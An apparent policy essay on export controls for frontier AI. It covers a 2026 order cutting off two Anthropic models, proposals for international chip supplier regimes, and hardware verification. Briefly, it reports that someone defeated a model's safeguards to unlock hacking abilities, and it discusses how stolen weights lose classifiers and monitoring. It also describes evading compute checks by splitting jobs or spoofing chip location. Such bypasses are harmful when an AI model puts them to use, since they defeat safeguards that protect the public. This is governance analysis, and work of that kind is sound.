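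The administration argued that it had to act quickly. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown how to defeat Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the workaround unlocked Mythos 5's full hacking abilities. If so, anyone with an account might have been able to use them, and a weeks-long review would have left them available throughout.

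Anthropic disputed the facts, saying the method was narrow and had exposed only routine defensive work. In its tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. Anthropic also said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards in place before the order and those in place after it, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this account, but it named the models it had tested, so others could check the comparison. Lutnick's letter contained no evidence against Anthropic's account.

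Some observers suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government could have ended the speculation by publishing its reasons.

The case for including Mythos 5 in the order was weaker than the case for including Fable 5. Mythos 5's users already worked without the cybersecurity safeguards, with the government's knowledge, so a way around those safeguards gave them nothing new. The order took the model away from people who were using it to find and fix flaws. DevX's *AI Safety Shouldn’t Mean Hitting the Kill Switch* summarises their complaint that attackers could keep using other tools in the meantime. Officials seem to have accepted at least part of this argument, because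 they restored Mythos 5 to some defenders four days before releasing Fable 5.

Allied defenders had to wait longer because the organisations approved on 26 June were American. Axios reports that losing the models had weakened allies' cyber capabilities. According to *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026), G7 leaders reportedly discussed a way for trusted partners to regain access, and EU officials later made a similar request. The European Commission was already promoting a package of laws to reduce dependence on foreign technology. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said one of its aims was that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems.

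In *The Anthropic episode*, the legal scholar Théodore Christakis argues that the order was certainly not a deliberate weapon against Europe, though it may have been either a legitimate or a disproportionate response to a security problem. He is probably right about the motive, since American customers lost the models too. But a hospital or ministry deciding whether to rely on an American model also has to consider what Washington can do by accident. Chavez doubts that European ownership rules would remove the risk, because a European service may still run on American chips or models. He notes that the allies were asking for guaranteed access more than for independence from American technology.

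### How it compares with losing SWIFT

Anthropic carried out the order within hours, whereas SWIFT took days to disconnect Iranian and Russian banks. Users of a hosted model also have no copy of their own, so Fable 5's customers lost all use of it. A Chinese laboratory that can no longer buy Nvidia chips can still use the ones it has.

SWIFT could be far more selective, however, because it knows which bank is behind each connection. It could remove seven Russian banks and leave the others. Anthropic knew its customers' accounts but could not reliably tell their nationality, and a single company account might serve employees from a dozen countries. Once Lutnick replaced nationality with a list of organisations, Anthropic could restore service to some and not others. A provider can therefore restrict access to a model fairly precisely if the government defines the restriction by customers the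 provider can identify.

Users can also leave an AI provider much more easily than banks can leave SWIFT. A software company can switch to another model on its own, and the new model's usefulness doesn't depend on whether anyone else switches. The company may have to rewrite some software and accept weaker results, but GPT-5.5 was available as an alternative throughout the eighteen days. By mid-July, Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, thought that competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and perhaps from the Chinese model Kimi 3, had forced Anthropic to keep Fable 5 in its subscription plans.

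The US government could close off some of these alternatives by sending letters to other American companies. OpenAI had already limited GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at its launch on 26 June, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. But Washington has no similar power over the Chinese developer of Kimi. American control of access therefore matters most for abilities that only American models have, and a cut-off could deny a foreign user those abilities only for the months Chinese developers need to catch up.

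### When the weights are out

All of this assumes that only the developer has the weights. If the developer publishes them or someone steals them, it can no longer disconnect anyone. Anyone who has the weights can copy them at almost no cost and run them on suitable chips in any country.

A thief who copied only Fable 5's weights would also leave its safeguards behind, because its classifiers were separate systems that ran alongside the model. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, the thief would probably have something close to Mythos 5. Anthropic solved the June problem by adding a classifier on its own servers, but it could not add one to a stolen copy. It also could not monitor that copy for misuse, as it does with customers by keeping their traffic for 30 days.

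US export rules generally exempt published software, and 4E091 left out models with published weights. A government that wants to keep a model from foreign users therefore has to act before its weights are published. Stealing a model does not exempt it, and prosecutors can pursue anyone who passes on a stolen copy. The threat of prosecution may deter a company with American customers, but it would do little to deter an intelligence agency.

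Once a model's weights are stolen, only control over the hardware remains. Pakistan had URENCO's centrifuge designs but still had to buy equipment, which gave suppliers some chance to notice. Someone with stolen weights needs much less, because the model is already finished and the chips to run it are on sale or for rent. Running it for a few hundred specialists takes far fewer chips than serving the public, and a Chinese company might rent enough of them abroad without reaching the November 2026 licence threshold. Chip controls could limit how widely the company used a stolen model, but they probably could not prevent it from using one.

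A stolen copy of a model loses some of its value over time as the developer builds better ones. An old model competes poorly as a commercial product, but if it can find flaws in software that nobody has updated, it remains just as useful to an attacker.

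## Proposals for a supplier group for AI

Since 2023, researchers have proposed several schemes under which governments would jointly control access to AI chips. Most borrow from nuclear controls, and some from aviation or banking. The proposals specify duties and penalties in far more detail than Pax Silica does, but no group of governments has adopted any of them.

### A Non-Proliferation Treaty for chips

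*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would work alongside a new International AI Agency, much as the NPT works alongside the IAEA. The agency would write standards for developing the most powerful models safely and securely, and check which countries applied them. Members of the agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country the agency had not found compliant.

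Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need to join at the start. Belfield notes that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three. The agreement would cover only about one in 400,000 chips, so it would leave most of the chip trade unaffected.

Members would begin by giving every advanced chip a unique number and recording each transfer in a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start it. If a chip went missing, its last recorded holder would be responsible. Auditors would check suppliers and data centres at random, which can work well even with few checks. If a company had secretly resold 5,000 of the 100,000 chips it claimed to hold, a random check of 100 chips would miss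 this less than 1 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰). Members would cut off countries outside the agency's system only after later chips had built-in security features. Belfield expects the threat of being cut off to be effective because chips become outdated too quickly to stockpile.

Kamel (2024), in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, objects that an exclusive club like the Nuclear Suppliers Group needs a wider political agreement with the countries it excludes, similar to the bargain in the NPT. Belfield replies that a compliant country would get the chips, and that the agency would also promote research and share its benefits. China would gain a way to earn the removal of export controls. But Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, partly because of fears of espionage. The offer to China means little unless the agency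 is willing to inspect Chinese data centres and China is willing to let the inspectors in.

### Chips as enriched uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium, and cites the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a precedent. The controls are meant to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states. The paper predicts that the great powers will instead restrain one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects, so in principle China could help run the controls, as the Soviet Union did in the nuclear group. But the paper's example of a breach is a facility in Singapore that reroutes its chips to China, so it is unclear whether China would be a partner or a target.

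A seller would need a licence naming the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Companies with good records could be exempt if they reported every resale or move. Officers would visit data centres and use tamper-evident cameras to check between visits that the chips were still there. They would also use satellite images to look for undeclared sites. Owners would have to let officials verify that old chips had been scrapped rather than resold. Anyone caught with unauthorised chips would face fines, prosecution or a ban on future purchases.

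Kamel identifies a weak point in the comparison with uranium. Nuclear inspectors work with fixed "significant quantities", such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235. No such figure exists for computing power, because better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed to train a given model. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 50,000 H100s for two months today, and the requirement halves every year. After five years, about 1,600 chips would be enough, so a far smaller theft would matter.

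Hendrycks and colleagues avoid part of this problem by tracking every advanced chip instead of only large clusters. They would permit a terrorist group none. They also cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used to train models and the models' scores on standard tests. This correlation supports controlling chips now, but it does not show that a particular capability will always need as many chips. As the number needed falls, older, unregistered chips could be enough.

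### Certifying whole countries

An earlier paper, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), proposes judging countries instead of companies. It borrows from aviation, where a UN agency audits how well each government supervises its airlines. If a government falls short, the United States can ban that country's airlines from US airports. A new International AI Organization would similarly certify that a country had adequate rules for civilian AI and enforced them.

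Under one version of the standards, a country would license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, companies that train large models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. National regulators would inspect the companies, though a small state could ask the organisation to do it. Certified countries would refuse to sell chips to uncertified countries or to import products that relied on uncertified countries' AI. The import ban matters because it would also hurt an uncertified country that made its own chips.

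Members of such agreements usually prefer to let others punish violators. Trager and colleagues suggest making both bans a condition of certification, so that a country that kept trading freely with violators would risk losing its own certificate. They acknowledge that this could also work in reverse, because if a few large markets left, others might follow.

The main difficulty is that the leading AI powers are rivals. The nuclear powers all wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, but the United States and China compete in AI itself, and each might use inspections to learn the other's secrets. Trager and colleagues reply that national regulators would deal with the companies, so foreign inspectors would not need to see inside them. The countries with the most advanced AI could also have reserved seats on the governing board, as their nuclear counterparts do at the IAEA. This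 might persuade the strongest countries to join, but weaker ones would have less reason to trust a refusal to certify them.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

Banks have to verify who their customers are and report suspicious ones. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the United States require the same of companies that rent out computing power and then persuade other countries to adopt matching rules.

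The checks would apply above a threshold of computing use, and cloud companies could work out from their bills which customers had crossed it. For example, a customer that rents 1,000 H100s for thirty days uses 720,000 chip-hours. At 40 per cent of its top speed, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the total is about 10²⁴ operations. Cloud companies would verify the identity of customers above the threshold, keep records and report any who matched a high-risk profile. They would refuse large amounts of computing power to companies on the American list of restricted buyers.

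Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on renting computing power to Chinese customers. A ban would cost American companies business and push China to build its own capacity, while a cloud company that keeps a customer can see how much computing power the customer uses and cut off access at any time.

Customers could evade the checks by dividing their work among several cloud companies, much as money launderers split up deposits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a calculation that the developers of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train, could have disguised the work as 58 jobs of 10²² operations each. Egan and Heim propose that cloud companies share information about customers, with government guidance on how to do so without breaking competition law. That would help among American companies, but a customer could still use a foreign one,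 so the scheme depends in the long run on other governments joining.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI provided for identity checks on foreign cloud customers, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The American chip rule of November 2026 partly revives the idea by requiring suppliers to consider who will rent the chips.

### A global pause button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes a system for stopping anyone in the world from training a model with more than an agreed amount of computing power. An international body would set the limit. Chipmakers would report what they produced and sold, owners would account for where their chips were, and cloud companies would check their customers. Governments could also cap chip production.

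The "pause button" could be offline licensing. Each chip would have a budget of operations, and once it was used up the chip would stop or slow down severely until its owner obtained a new licence. A budget of 10²¹ operations would last an H100 about a month at the speed assumed above. In an emergency, the licensing body could stop renewing licences, and the chips would use up their budgets within weeks. The chips wouldn't need an internet connection, because the licence could arrive on a physical device.

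Al Ramiah and colleagues partly address the problem of the moving threshold by proposing that an expert panel lower it when a new model matches an older one's test scores with less computing power. The panel would need to act quickly and leave a wide safety margin, because tests may miss dangerous abilities.

A stronger objection to Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan is that the hardware is not ready. They estimate that a software update could add offline licensing to existing chips within a year, but a capable adversary could tamper with it. Secure processors that would resist tampering need several more years of research. They propose working on both at once and using the software version until the secure processors are ready.

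Limits on each chip or cluster also fail if a developer can train one model across many places. Google DeepMind researchers have shown that large-scale training can work with a hundredth of the connection speed it used to need. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the model) across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small compared with the leading ones, and it is uncertain whether the method can keep up as the leading models grow.

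### What hardware can verify

Ansari surveyed 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips and rated how close each was to use. The table gives a selection.

| Method | What it would do | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Let inspectors visit data centres and examine the chips | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | Reveal large clusters by their electricity use | Usable now, but imprecise |
| Chip registry | Record each chip's owner from factory to scrapping | Near-term |
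| Location check | Show roughly where a chip is | Near-term in software |
| On-chip meter | Count the operations a chip performs | Needs research |
| Proof of training | Let inspectors replay parts of a training run from saved records | Needs research |
| Off-switch | Stop a chip whose licence has expired | Needs research |
| Joint approval | Let a large training run start only if several parties agree | Speculative |

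The location check relies on the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a coded question and gets the right answer 4 milliseconds later, the signals have travelled at most 1,200 km there and back, so the chip is within 600 km of the server. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 km away, could not answer in less than 30 milliseconds. Belfield puts the extra delay for a chip diverted from Europe to China at a few microseconds, which is far too low. A slow answer proves little, because the network may be congested. The secret code used to answer must also stay inside the chip, or a smuggler could leave a copy on a computer in Singapore to answer for it. Ansari reports that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

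Most of the methods that could show what a chip is doing, rather than just where it is, or automatically stop a forbidden training run still need research. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop such features and another 4 years for enough chips to have them. Work that began in April 2026, when the survey appeared, would therefore finish between late 2031 and 2034. But governments can require new features only while a few companies in friendly countries make the best chips, and Ansari thinks that could end around 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one. The ratings are Ansari's own reading of published work, and secret projects may be further along.

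Verification hardware can be useful even if it can be broken. A government with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protections on a single chip, but defeating them on thousands would be very expensive. Ansari argues that tampering only needs to leave traces that inspectors can find, which is also the standard the IAEA applies. Remote off-switches also face a political obstacle, since few countries would buy chips that a foreign government could turn off.

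A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), shows how governments could supervise the use of AI chips before the hardware is ready. Inspectors would stay at large data centres and measure their power use, heat and network traffic. A country that accepted this supervision could keep using its chips as long as the measurements showed that operators ran only permitted work on them. Otherwise, the operators would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. This needs no new technology, but a government might have to shut down valuable data centres merely because inspectors could not rule out a violation.

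### Newer versions in 2026

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes an international body that would negotiate safety standards, use secure processors attached to the chips to certify compliance, and audit disputed results. The checks would take place locally to protect each country's secrets. Like the IAEA, the body would depend on governments to restrict exports. It would also depend on the kind of processor that Ansari says needs more research.

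*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes going further by limiting research that makes a given amount of computing power more useful. For example, an agreement might cap computer code at 5 per cent of a model's training data and require the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. Such limits would slow the fall in the number of chips needed to reach a given level of capability, but they would also be harder to police, since inspectors would have to examine a company's data and methods. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) is more optimistic, arguing that governments can limit how companies develop and release advanced models in ways that independent auditors can check.

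Company leaders have proposed a group as well. At the G7 summit in France in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for shared rules on access to the most advanced models and a chip trade framework that would exclude China, according to ICT Business' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group*. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum to agree on testing standards. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that governments at the summit discussed access to American models for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies.

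American leadership is a problem because the leading supplier also competes with its allies. About two weeks after the summit, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was keeping allies from the most powerful models while criticising Europe for its weak AI industry. An ally might reasonably fear that a US-led group would protect American companies as well as security. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that the United States has to offset the uneven costs its controls impose on allied economies. Payments or guaranteed access might keep allies in the group, though a guarantee would have to hold even if Washington changed its policy.

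These proposals offer little to China. *Treat AI Like Nukes* (ChinaTechNews, September 2026) summarised an article by Liao Fan, who heads an institute at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Liao criticised exclusive technology blocs and called for regulation centred on the United Nations. In July, the UN had brought together all 193 member states for its first global dialogue on governing AI. Regulation through the UN would give every country a voice, but it would also bring in the rivalries that a small group of suppliers could avoid.

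A limit covering both the United States and China became less likely that month. Trump rejected a slowdown because he wanted America to stay ahead, while Xi Jinping promoted a Chinese-led network for sharing open-source AI with developing countries. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the executive who had proposed slowing down conceded that the two countries might never achieve a verifiable limit.

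## Which design features carry over to chips and models

Most of the proposals copy a whole institution, such as the NPT or the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But those institutions succeeded or failed because of particular features, some of which may not apply to AI. Which features carry over also depends on what a government wants to control. Chips are physical goods, model weights are files, and hosted access (using a model on its developer's servers) is a service.

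### Few suppliers

France closed off Pakistan's route to a reprocessing plant by cancelling one contract, while Britain approached eleven governments about inverters and still left out several possible suppliers. In the case of SWIFT, only one operator had to act.

Chips are better suited to supplier controls than the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use items, because a government needs to control only one essential step in making them, and some steps have a single manufacturer. Each of the dual-use items has 6 to 59 manufacturers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) reports that in 2020 TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for chips of 10 nanometres and below, and Samsung had the rest.

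Few companies can train a leading model, so Sastry and colleagues rate the supply of trained models as highly concentrated too. That concentration lasts only until someone publishes comparable weights. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

A foreign user who loses hosted access to an American model can turn to a Chinese one. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI measures this gap with an index of general ability, so a particular skill, such as finding software flaws, could spread faster or more slowly.

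### How long a substitute takes

Pakistan, India's computer builders and Russia's importers all found substitutes eventually, so what matters is how long a substitute takes.

A buyer with too few chips may not need to find more, because better methods keep reducing the number needed for a given capability. Suppose that training a model with that capability takes 10,000 chips today and a restricted buyer has 1,000. If the requirement halves every year, the buyer will have enough after about 3.3 years. In general, a buyer with 1/*k* of the necessary computing power waits log *k* / log *r* years, where *r* is the factor by which the requirement falls each year.

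Most estimates of *r* are higher than 2. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a rate of about 3. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 needed only about 1,000 in 2024. Epoch AI's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) looked for the models that reached each level of capability with the least training, and concluded in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that *r* might be 60.

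| Yearly fall in the computing power needed | Basis | Wait for a buyer with a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | Assumption in the example; low end of Epoch AI's range | 3.3 years |
| 3× | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 2.1 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 1 year |
| 50× to 60× | High end of Epoch AI's range; MIRI | 7 months |

The evidence for these rates is limited. Companies often keep their training figures secret, and the tests become too easy for new models within a few years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about 3× a year, but it bases this on the falling price of running open models rather than the cost of training them.

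A restricted buyer may also gain less from algorithmic progress than the average developer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many of the measured gains appear only at large scale. In its experiments, replacing an older design with the Transformer, which underlies today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 6.3 in a training run of 10¹⁵ operations and by a factor of 26 in one thirty times larger. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a breakdown of the gains from 2012 to 2023 in which only a factor of 2.6 was independent of scale. If a buyer with a tenth of a leading company's computing power got only the scale-independent gains, it would need more than 25 years to make up the tenfold difference. That is an extreme case, because a tenth is still a great deal of computing power and the breakdown leaves out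 better training data.

Hosted access can shorten the wait by making distillation possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation can cut the computing power needed by a factor of several, though probably not ten. If it cuts it by a factor of four, the buyer in the example has to make up only the remaining factor of 2.5. At 3× a year, that takes ten months instead of 25. This is a good argument for the layered approach in Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), which would combine limits on training with limits on who may query a model and how much.

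According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A buyer with a tenth of the leader's computing power and a fixed supply would reach today's best capability after a year at Epoch AI's best-guess rate, but would then have a fiftieth of the leader's computing power.

If the buyer's supply grows as fast as the leader's, the lag stays constant. With fivefold annual growth in computing power and a threefold annual gain in efficiency, the leader advances by a factor of 15 a year, so a buyer with a tenth of its computing power is about ten months behind. China has perhaps a fifth to a seventh of American capacity, which by the same calculation puts it seven to nine months behind, or five to six if efficiency improves tenfold a year. The observed average lag is seven months. The agreement may be partly luck,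 because nobody outside the companies knows how much of that capacity goes into their largest training runs. But the calculation may explain why a large advantage in chips has produced a lead of only months.

China's own chips are a poor substitute for Nvidia's in training models. Epoch AI expects the gap in calculating speed between Huawei's best chip and Nvidia's to reach about 17.5× next year. Chinese chips are better suited to running a finished model, where memory speed matters more. Huawei's new 950DT may match Nvidia's B300 in memory speed per dollar if it sells for around $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes.

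Weights are the weakest case, since someone with a copy needs no substitute. With hosted access, only the newest abilities are hard to replace.

### Counting and tracing

Nuclear inspectors can weigh declared material and check it against the records. Cold War limits on computers failed partly because they applied to single machines, which buyers could link together.

Governments can count chips, but border guards cannot use radiation detectors to find them, as they can with nuclear material. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold. A registry of new chips alone would soon cover most AI computing power, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the latest year's sales make up 60 per cent of all the AI computing power ever sold, and the last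 two years' sales 84 per cent. The unregistered chips would still matter, since they include those that smugglers have already delivered.

A chip's location does not show how it is being used. ChinaTalk argues that the United States cannot know how China uses its computing power without customer checks. Data centres can also monitor their power use and network traffic for patterns typical of AI training. Ansari reports that software trained on such signals has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work.

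The weights of the largest open models total about a terabyte, as Barnett notes, and take a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. A government that promised to delete a dangerous model could not prove to its rivals that no copy remained. Controls on weights therefore have to prevent the first unauthorised copy.

Hosted access leaves the best records because the provider handles every request. Distillation on a useful scale should be visible in those records. According to Epoch AI, researchers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 model with about 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text), and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. The provider knows less about who is behind an account, and a determined customer can spread its requests over thousands of accounts.

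### Decisions among rivals

Requiring unanimity protected the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines from formal weakening, but in the Wassenaar Arrangement it let Russia block new controls. Unanimity therefore suits rules that seldom need to change.

Chip thresholds need frequent changes. Some Nuclear Suppliers Group amendments took four years to become American law. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the computing power needed for a given capability falls to about an eightieth over four years. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing such thresholds at least once a year. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ operations and lets officials change it, but Ansari points out that the Act contains no formula for doing so. Members of a chip group could agree unanimously on the purpose of the controls and on a formula, then leave the yearly figure to a technical committee. A hostile member would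 then need other members' support to block an update.

For model weights, what happens when members disagree matters more than the voting rule, because publication can't be reversed. If a company may publish unless the members jointly object, a single veto can block the objection and let the weights out permanently, whereas if the company must wait for their approval, a veto only delays publication. Neither rule binds a developer in a country outside the group. Providers of hosted models can restore access within hours, so one government could reasonably cut off a dangerous model first and consult its allies afterwards, provided the order lapses unless they agree.

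### Refusals and undercutting

The nuclear group's denial notices and duty to consult have not stopped companies in member states from supplying sensitive buyers. WorldECR (2020) describes a study of 87 Indian companies known to have bought goods for more than one nuclear facility outside international inspection. Of the 124,089 imports associated with them from January 2017 to July 2019, 92 per cent came from companies in member states. Many of these were probably ordinary goods that needed no licence, so the figure is not a count of violations, but it shows how much trade a supplier group has to watch among its own members.

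Sharing export denials among governments would suit chips well, because a laboratory that cannot buy or rent them in one country will try another. But in the largest case of undercutting discussed in 2026, the United States would have been the one undercutting. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million Nvidia H200s to China that year would have given China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. A duty to consult would therefore have to bind the United States too.

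AI companies could tell one another which customers they have cut off for distilling their models, much as Nuclear Suppliers Group members notify one another when they refuse an export. The notices would have to arrive within hours, since a customer can open an account elsewhere the same day. They would not help with models whose weights are already published, because no company can refuse access to those.

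### Conditions after delivery

Nuclear suppliers rely on the buyer's promises about use and resale. British officials compare each *Export of nuclear equipment, material and technology* application with earlier ones from the same user to see which assurances still apply. The conditions on Cold War supercomputers went further. Buyers had reason to obey them because the machines needed the manufacturer's engineers.

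AI chips need much less support from their maker. For now, a supplier's main leverage over a buyer is the ability to refuse the next order, though offline licensing could add to this. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters that record how many operations it performs, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them.

Developers might be able to export weights safely inside secure hardware that runs a model without revealing it. An ally could then host an American model in its own data centre without obtaining a usable copy. Ansari reported in April 2026 that this technology did not yet work across several AI chips at once, which large models require. Without it, a developer that hands over weights cannot control what happens to them, though it can sue or threaten the recipient.

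The provider of a hosted model can change the conditions of use at any time, as Anthropic did when it added a new classifier in June. No nuclear supplier has had comparable control over equipment it has already sold.

### Reach over foreign companies

Extraterritorial control works when the foreign company needs something else from the country imposing it. European companies ignored American orders about the Soviet pipeline in 1982, but European banks obeyed American sanctions on Iran in 2018 because they could not do without dollars.

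Chipmakers and cloud companies are in the same position as the banks, since nearly all of them depend on American designs, tools or customers. Sastry and colleagues warn that the power this gives the United States can weaken with use if others build a supply chain without American parts.

The United States briefly claimed authority over the weights of models that foreigners trained on American chips. It would have had trouble enforcing this, because weight files don't reliably show which chips produced them. When models are offered as a hosted service, the United States can regulate access for every customer of an American provider, but it has no such control over Chinese developers.

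### Rewards for compliance

SIPRI (2025) describes the NPT as a delicate balance that depends partly on sharing peaceful nuclear technology. Sharing that technology gave suppliers leverage over South Korea. Iran lost access to SWIFT for a second time in 2018, which shows that rewards must also last.

Chips make a good reward because buyers need new ones every few years. Performance per dollar has grown 49 per cent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. A country stuck with three-year-old chips therefore pays about 3.3 times as much as its competitors for the same computing power.

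Model weights are a poor reward for an ally because the provider cannot take them back. Hosted access gives the ally the same abilities without handing over the weights, but the provider can cut it off, which protects the provider and puts the ally at risk. After June, a foreign hospital would want guaranteed access with a notice period before any cutoff, and perhaps a secure copy of the model in its own country.

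### Predictable, limited use

Each disconnection from SWIFT gave other countries a reason to prepare to be cut off themselves. Similarly, Chatham House says that erratic American policy on chips has made planning difficult for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, and argues that countries should be careful about relying on AI systems they do not control.

Governments can set public thresholds for both chips and weights, so companies can know in advance what needs a licence. However, designers can aim just below a threshold, as Nvidia did with the H20. A government can reduce this problem without becoming unpredictable by publishing the purpose of the control along with the number and adding a catch-all for products that defeat that purpose.

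Predictability matters most for hosted access, because customers can easily switch providers. The June letter gave no threshold, evidence or end date. An order that named the dangerous ability, applied to every model that had it and expired after a fixed period would have given foreign customers less reason to look for other providers.

### The features side by side

The ratings in the table are judgements based on the evidence above and assume today's technology.

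| Feature | Chips | Model weights | Hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Strong: one company at some steps | Strong only until comparable weights are public, about four months | Moderate: Chinese services are about seven months behind |
| No timely substitute | Moderate: a delay of months to a few years | Weak: a copy is as good as the original | Weak, except for the newest abilities |
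| Counting and tracing | Strong for new chips, weaker for old ones | Weak: copying takes hours and leaves no shortage | Strong for use, weaker for identity |
| Decision rule that survives rivalry | Moderate: thresholds need yearly changes | Weak: one outside publisher is enough to defeat it | Moderate: governments can reverse mistakes |
| Shared denials, no undercutting | Strong if Washington is bound too | Weak after release | Moderate: notices must arrive within hours |
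| Conditions after delivery | Moderate: future sales now, hardware later | Weak without secure hardware | Strong |
| Reach over foreign companies | Strong for now | Weak | Strong through American providers, absent over Chinese ones |
| Rewards for compliance | Strong: buyers keep needing new chips | Weak: nobody can take the reward back | Strong, if the guarantee is credible |
| Predictable, limited use | Feasible, but the record is poor | Feasible before release | Feasible, but the first use was unpredictable |

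### Where the features conflict

It is hard for a government to act quickly and also win its allies' consent. During six months of negotiation, the computing power needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 1.7 at the rate of 3× a year, and by more than 3 at 10× a year. Advance notice also lets buyers stock up, as Chinese factories did before the Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023. But if a government acts alone, its allies may not enforce the controls. How far to favour speed should depend on whether a mistake can be reversed. It makes sense to stop a publication of weights or a large shipment of chips immediately and debate the decision afterwards, while a permanent rule on who may use hosted models can wait for agreement.

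A small group can agree more easily, and five countries would be enough to control advanced chips. But those five would decide what everyone else could buy while their own companies competed in the same markets. Even with 48 members, the Nuclear Suppliers Group is still accused of being a cartel. In *Going Nuclear?*, Backovsky and Bryson (2023) suggest that the IAEA earned its legitimacy through technical skill and a secretariat with some political independence. In 2003 the IAEA's head told the Security Council that inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, contradicting the United States, the agency's most powerful member.

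This suggests giving the two jobs to different groups. A few suppliers would withhold chips, and an independent body with wider membership would judge who had complied. Belfield proposes roughly this arrangement. The suppliers would have to accept some verdicts they disliked, including ones allowing sales to a country they distrusted. The United States probably would not accept this today.

The third conflict is over whether to include China. The Soviet Union could belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group but not to CoCom, which existed to keep Western technology from the Soviet bloc. China cannot join an AI group whose purpose is to preserve an American lead. But if the purpose is to prevent any developer from training or releasing a model that could cause a catastrophe, an agreement without China would leave out the second-largest AI power.

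Among the three objects of control, China's exclusion matters least for chips, because Huawei's output is so small, and most for weights, because a single Chinese release can give everyone what the members are withholding. The United States and China might therefore cooperate on a narrow class of dangerous weights while remaining opponents over chips, much as Washington and Moscow shared intelligence on South Africa's weapons programme while CoCom was still in force. Verification would still be difficult. Barnett notes that states may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres, and a rival cannot tell an honest refusal from a dishonest one.

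### Is AI too different from nuclear technology?

Some critics think these comparisons are misleading because AI has thousands of uses, while enriched uranium has few. AI is also software that spreads easily, and nobody knows exactly how it would cause a disaster. Nuclear controls took decades to develop, mostly in response to crises.

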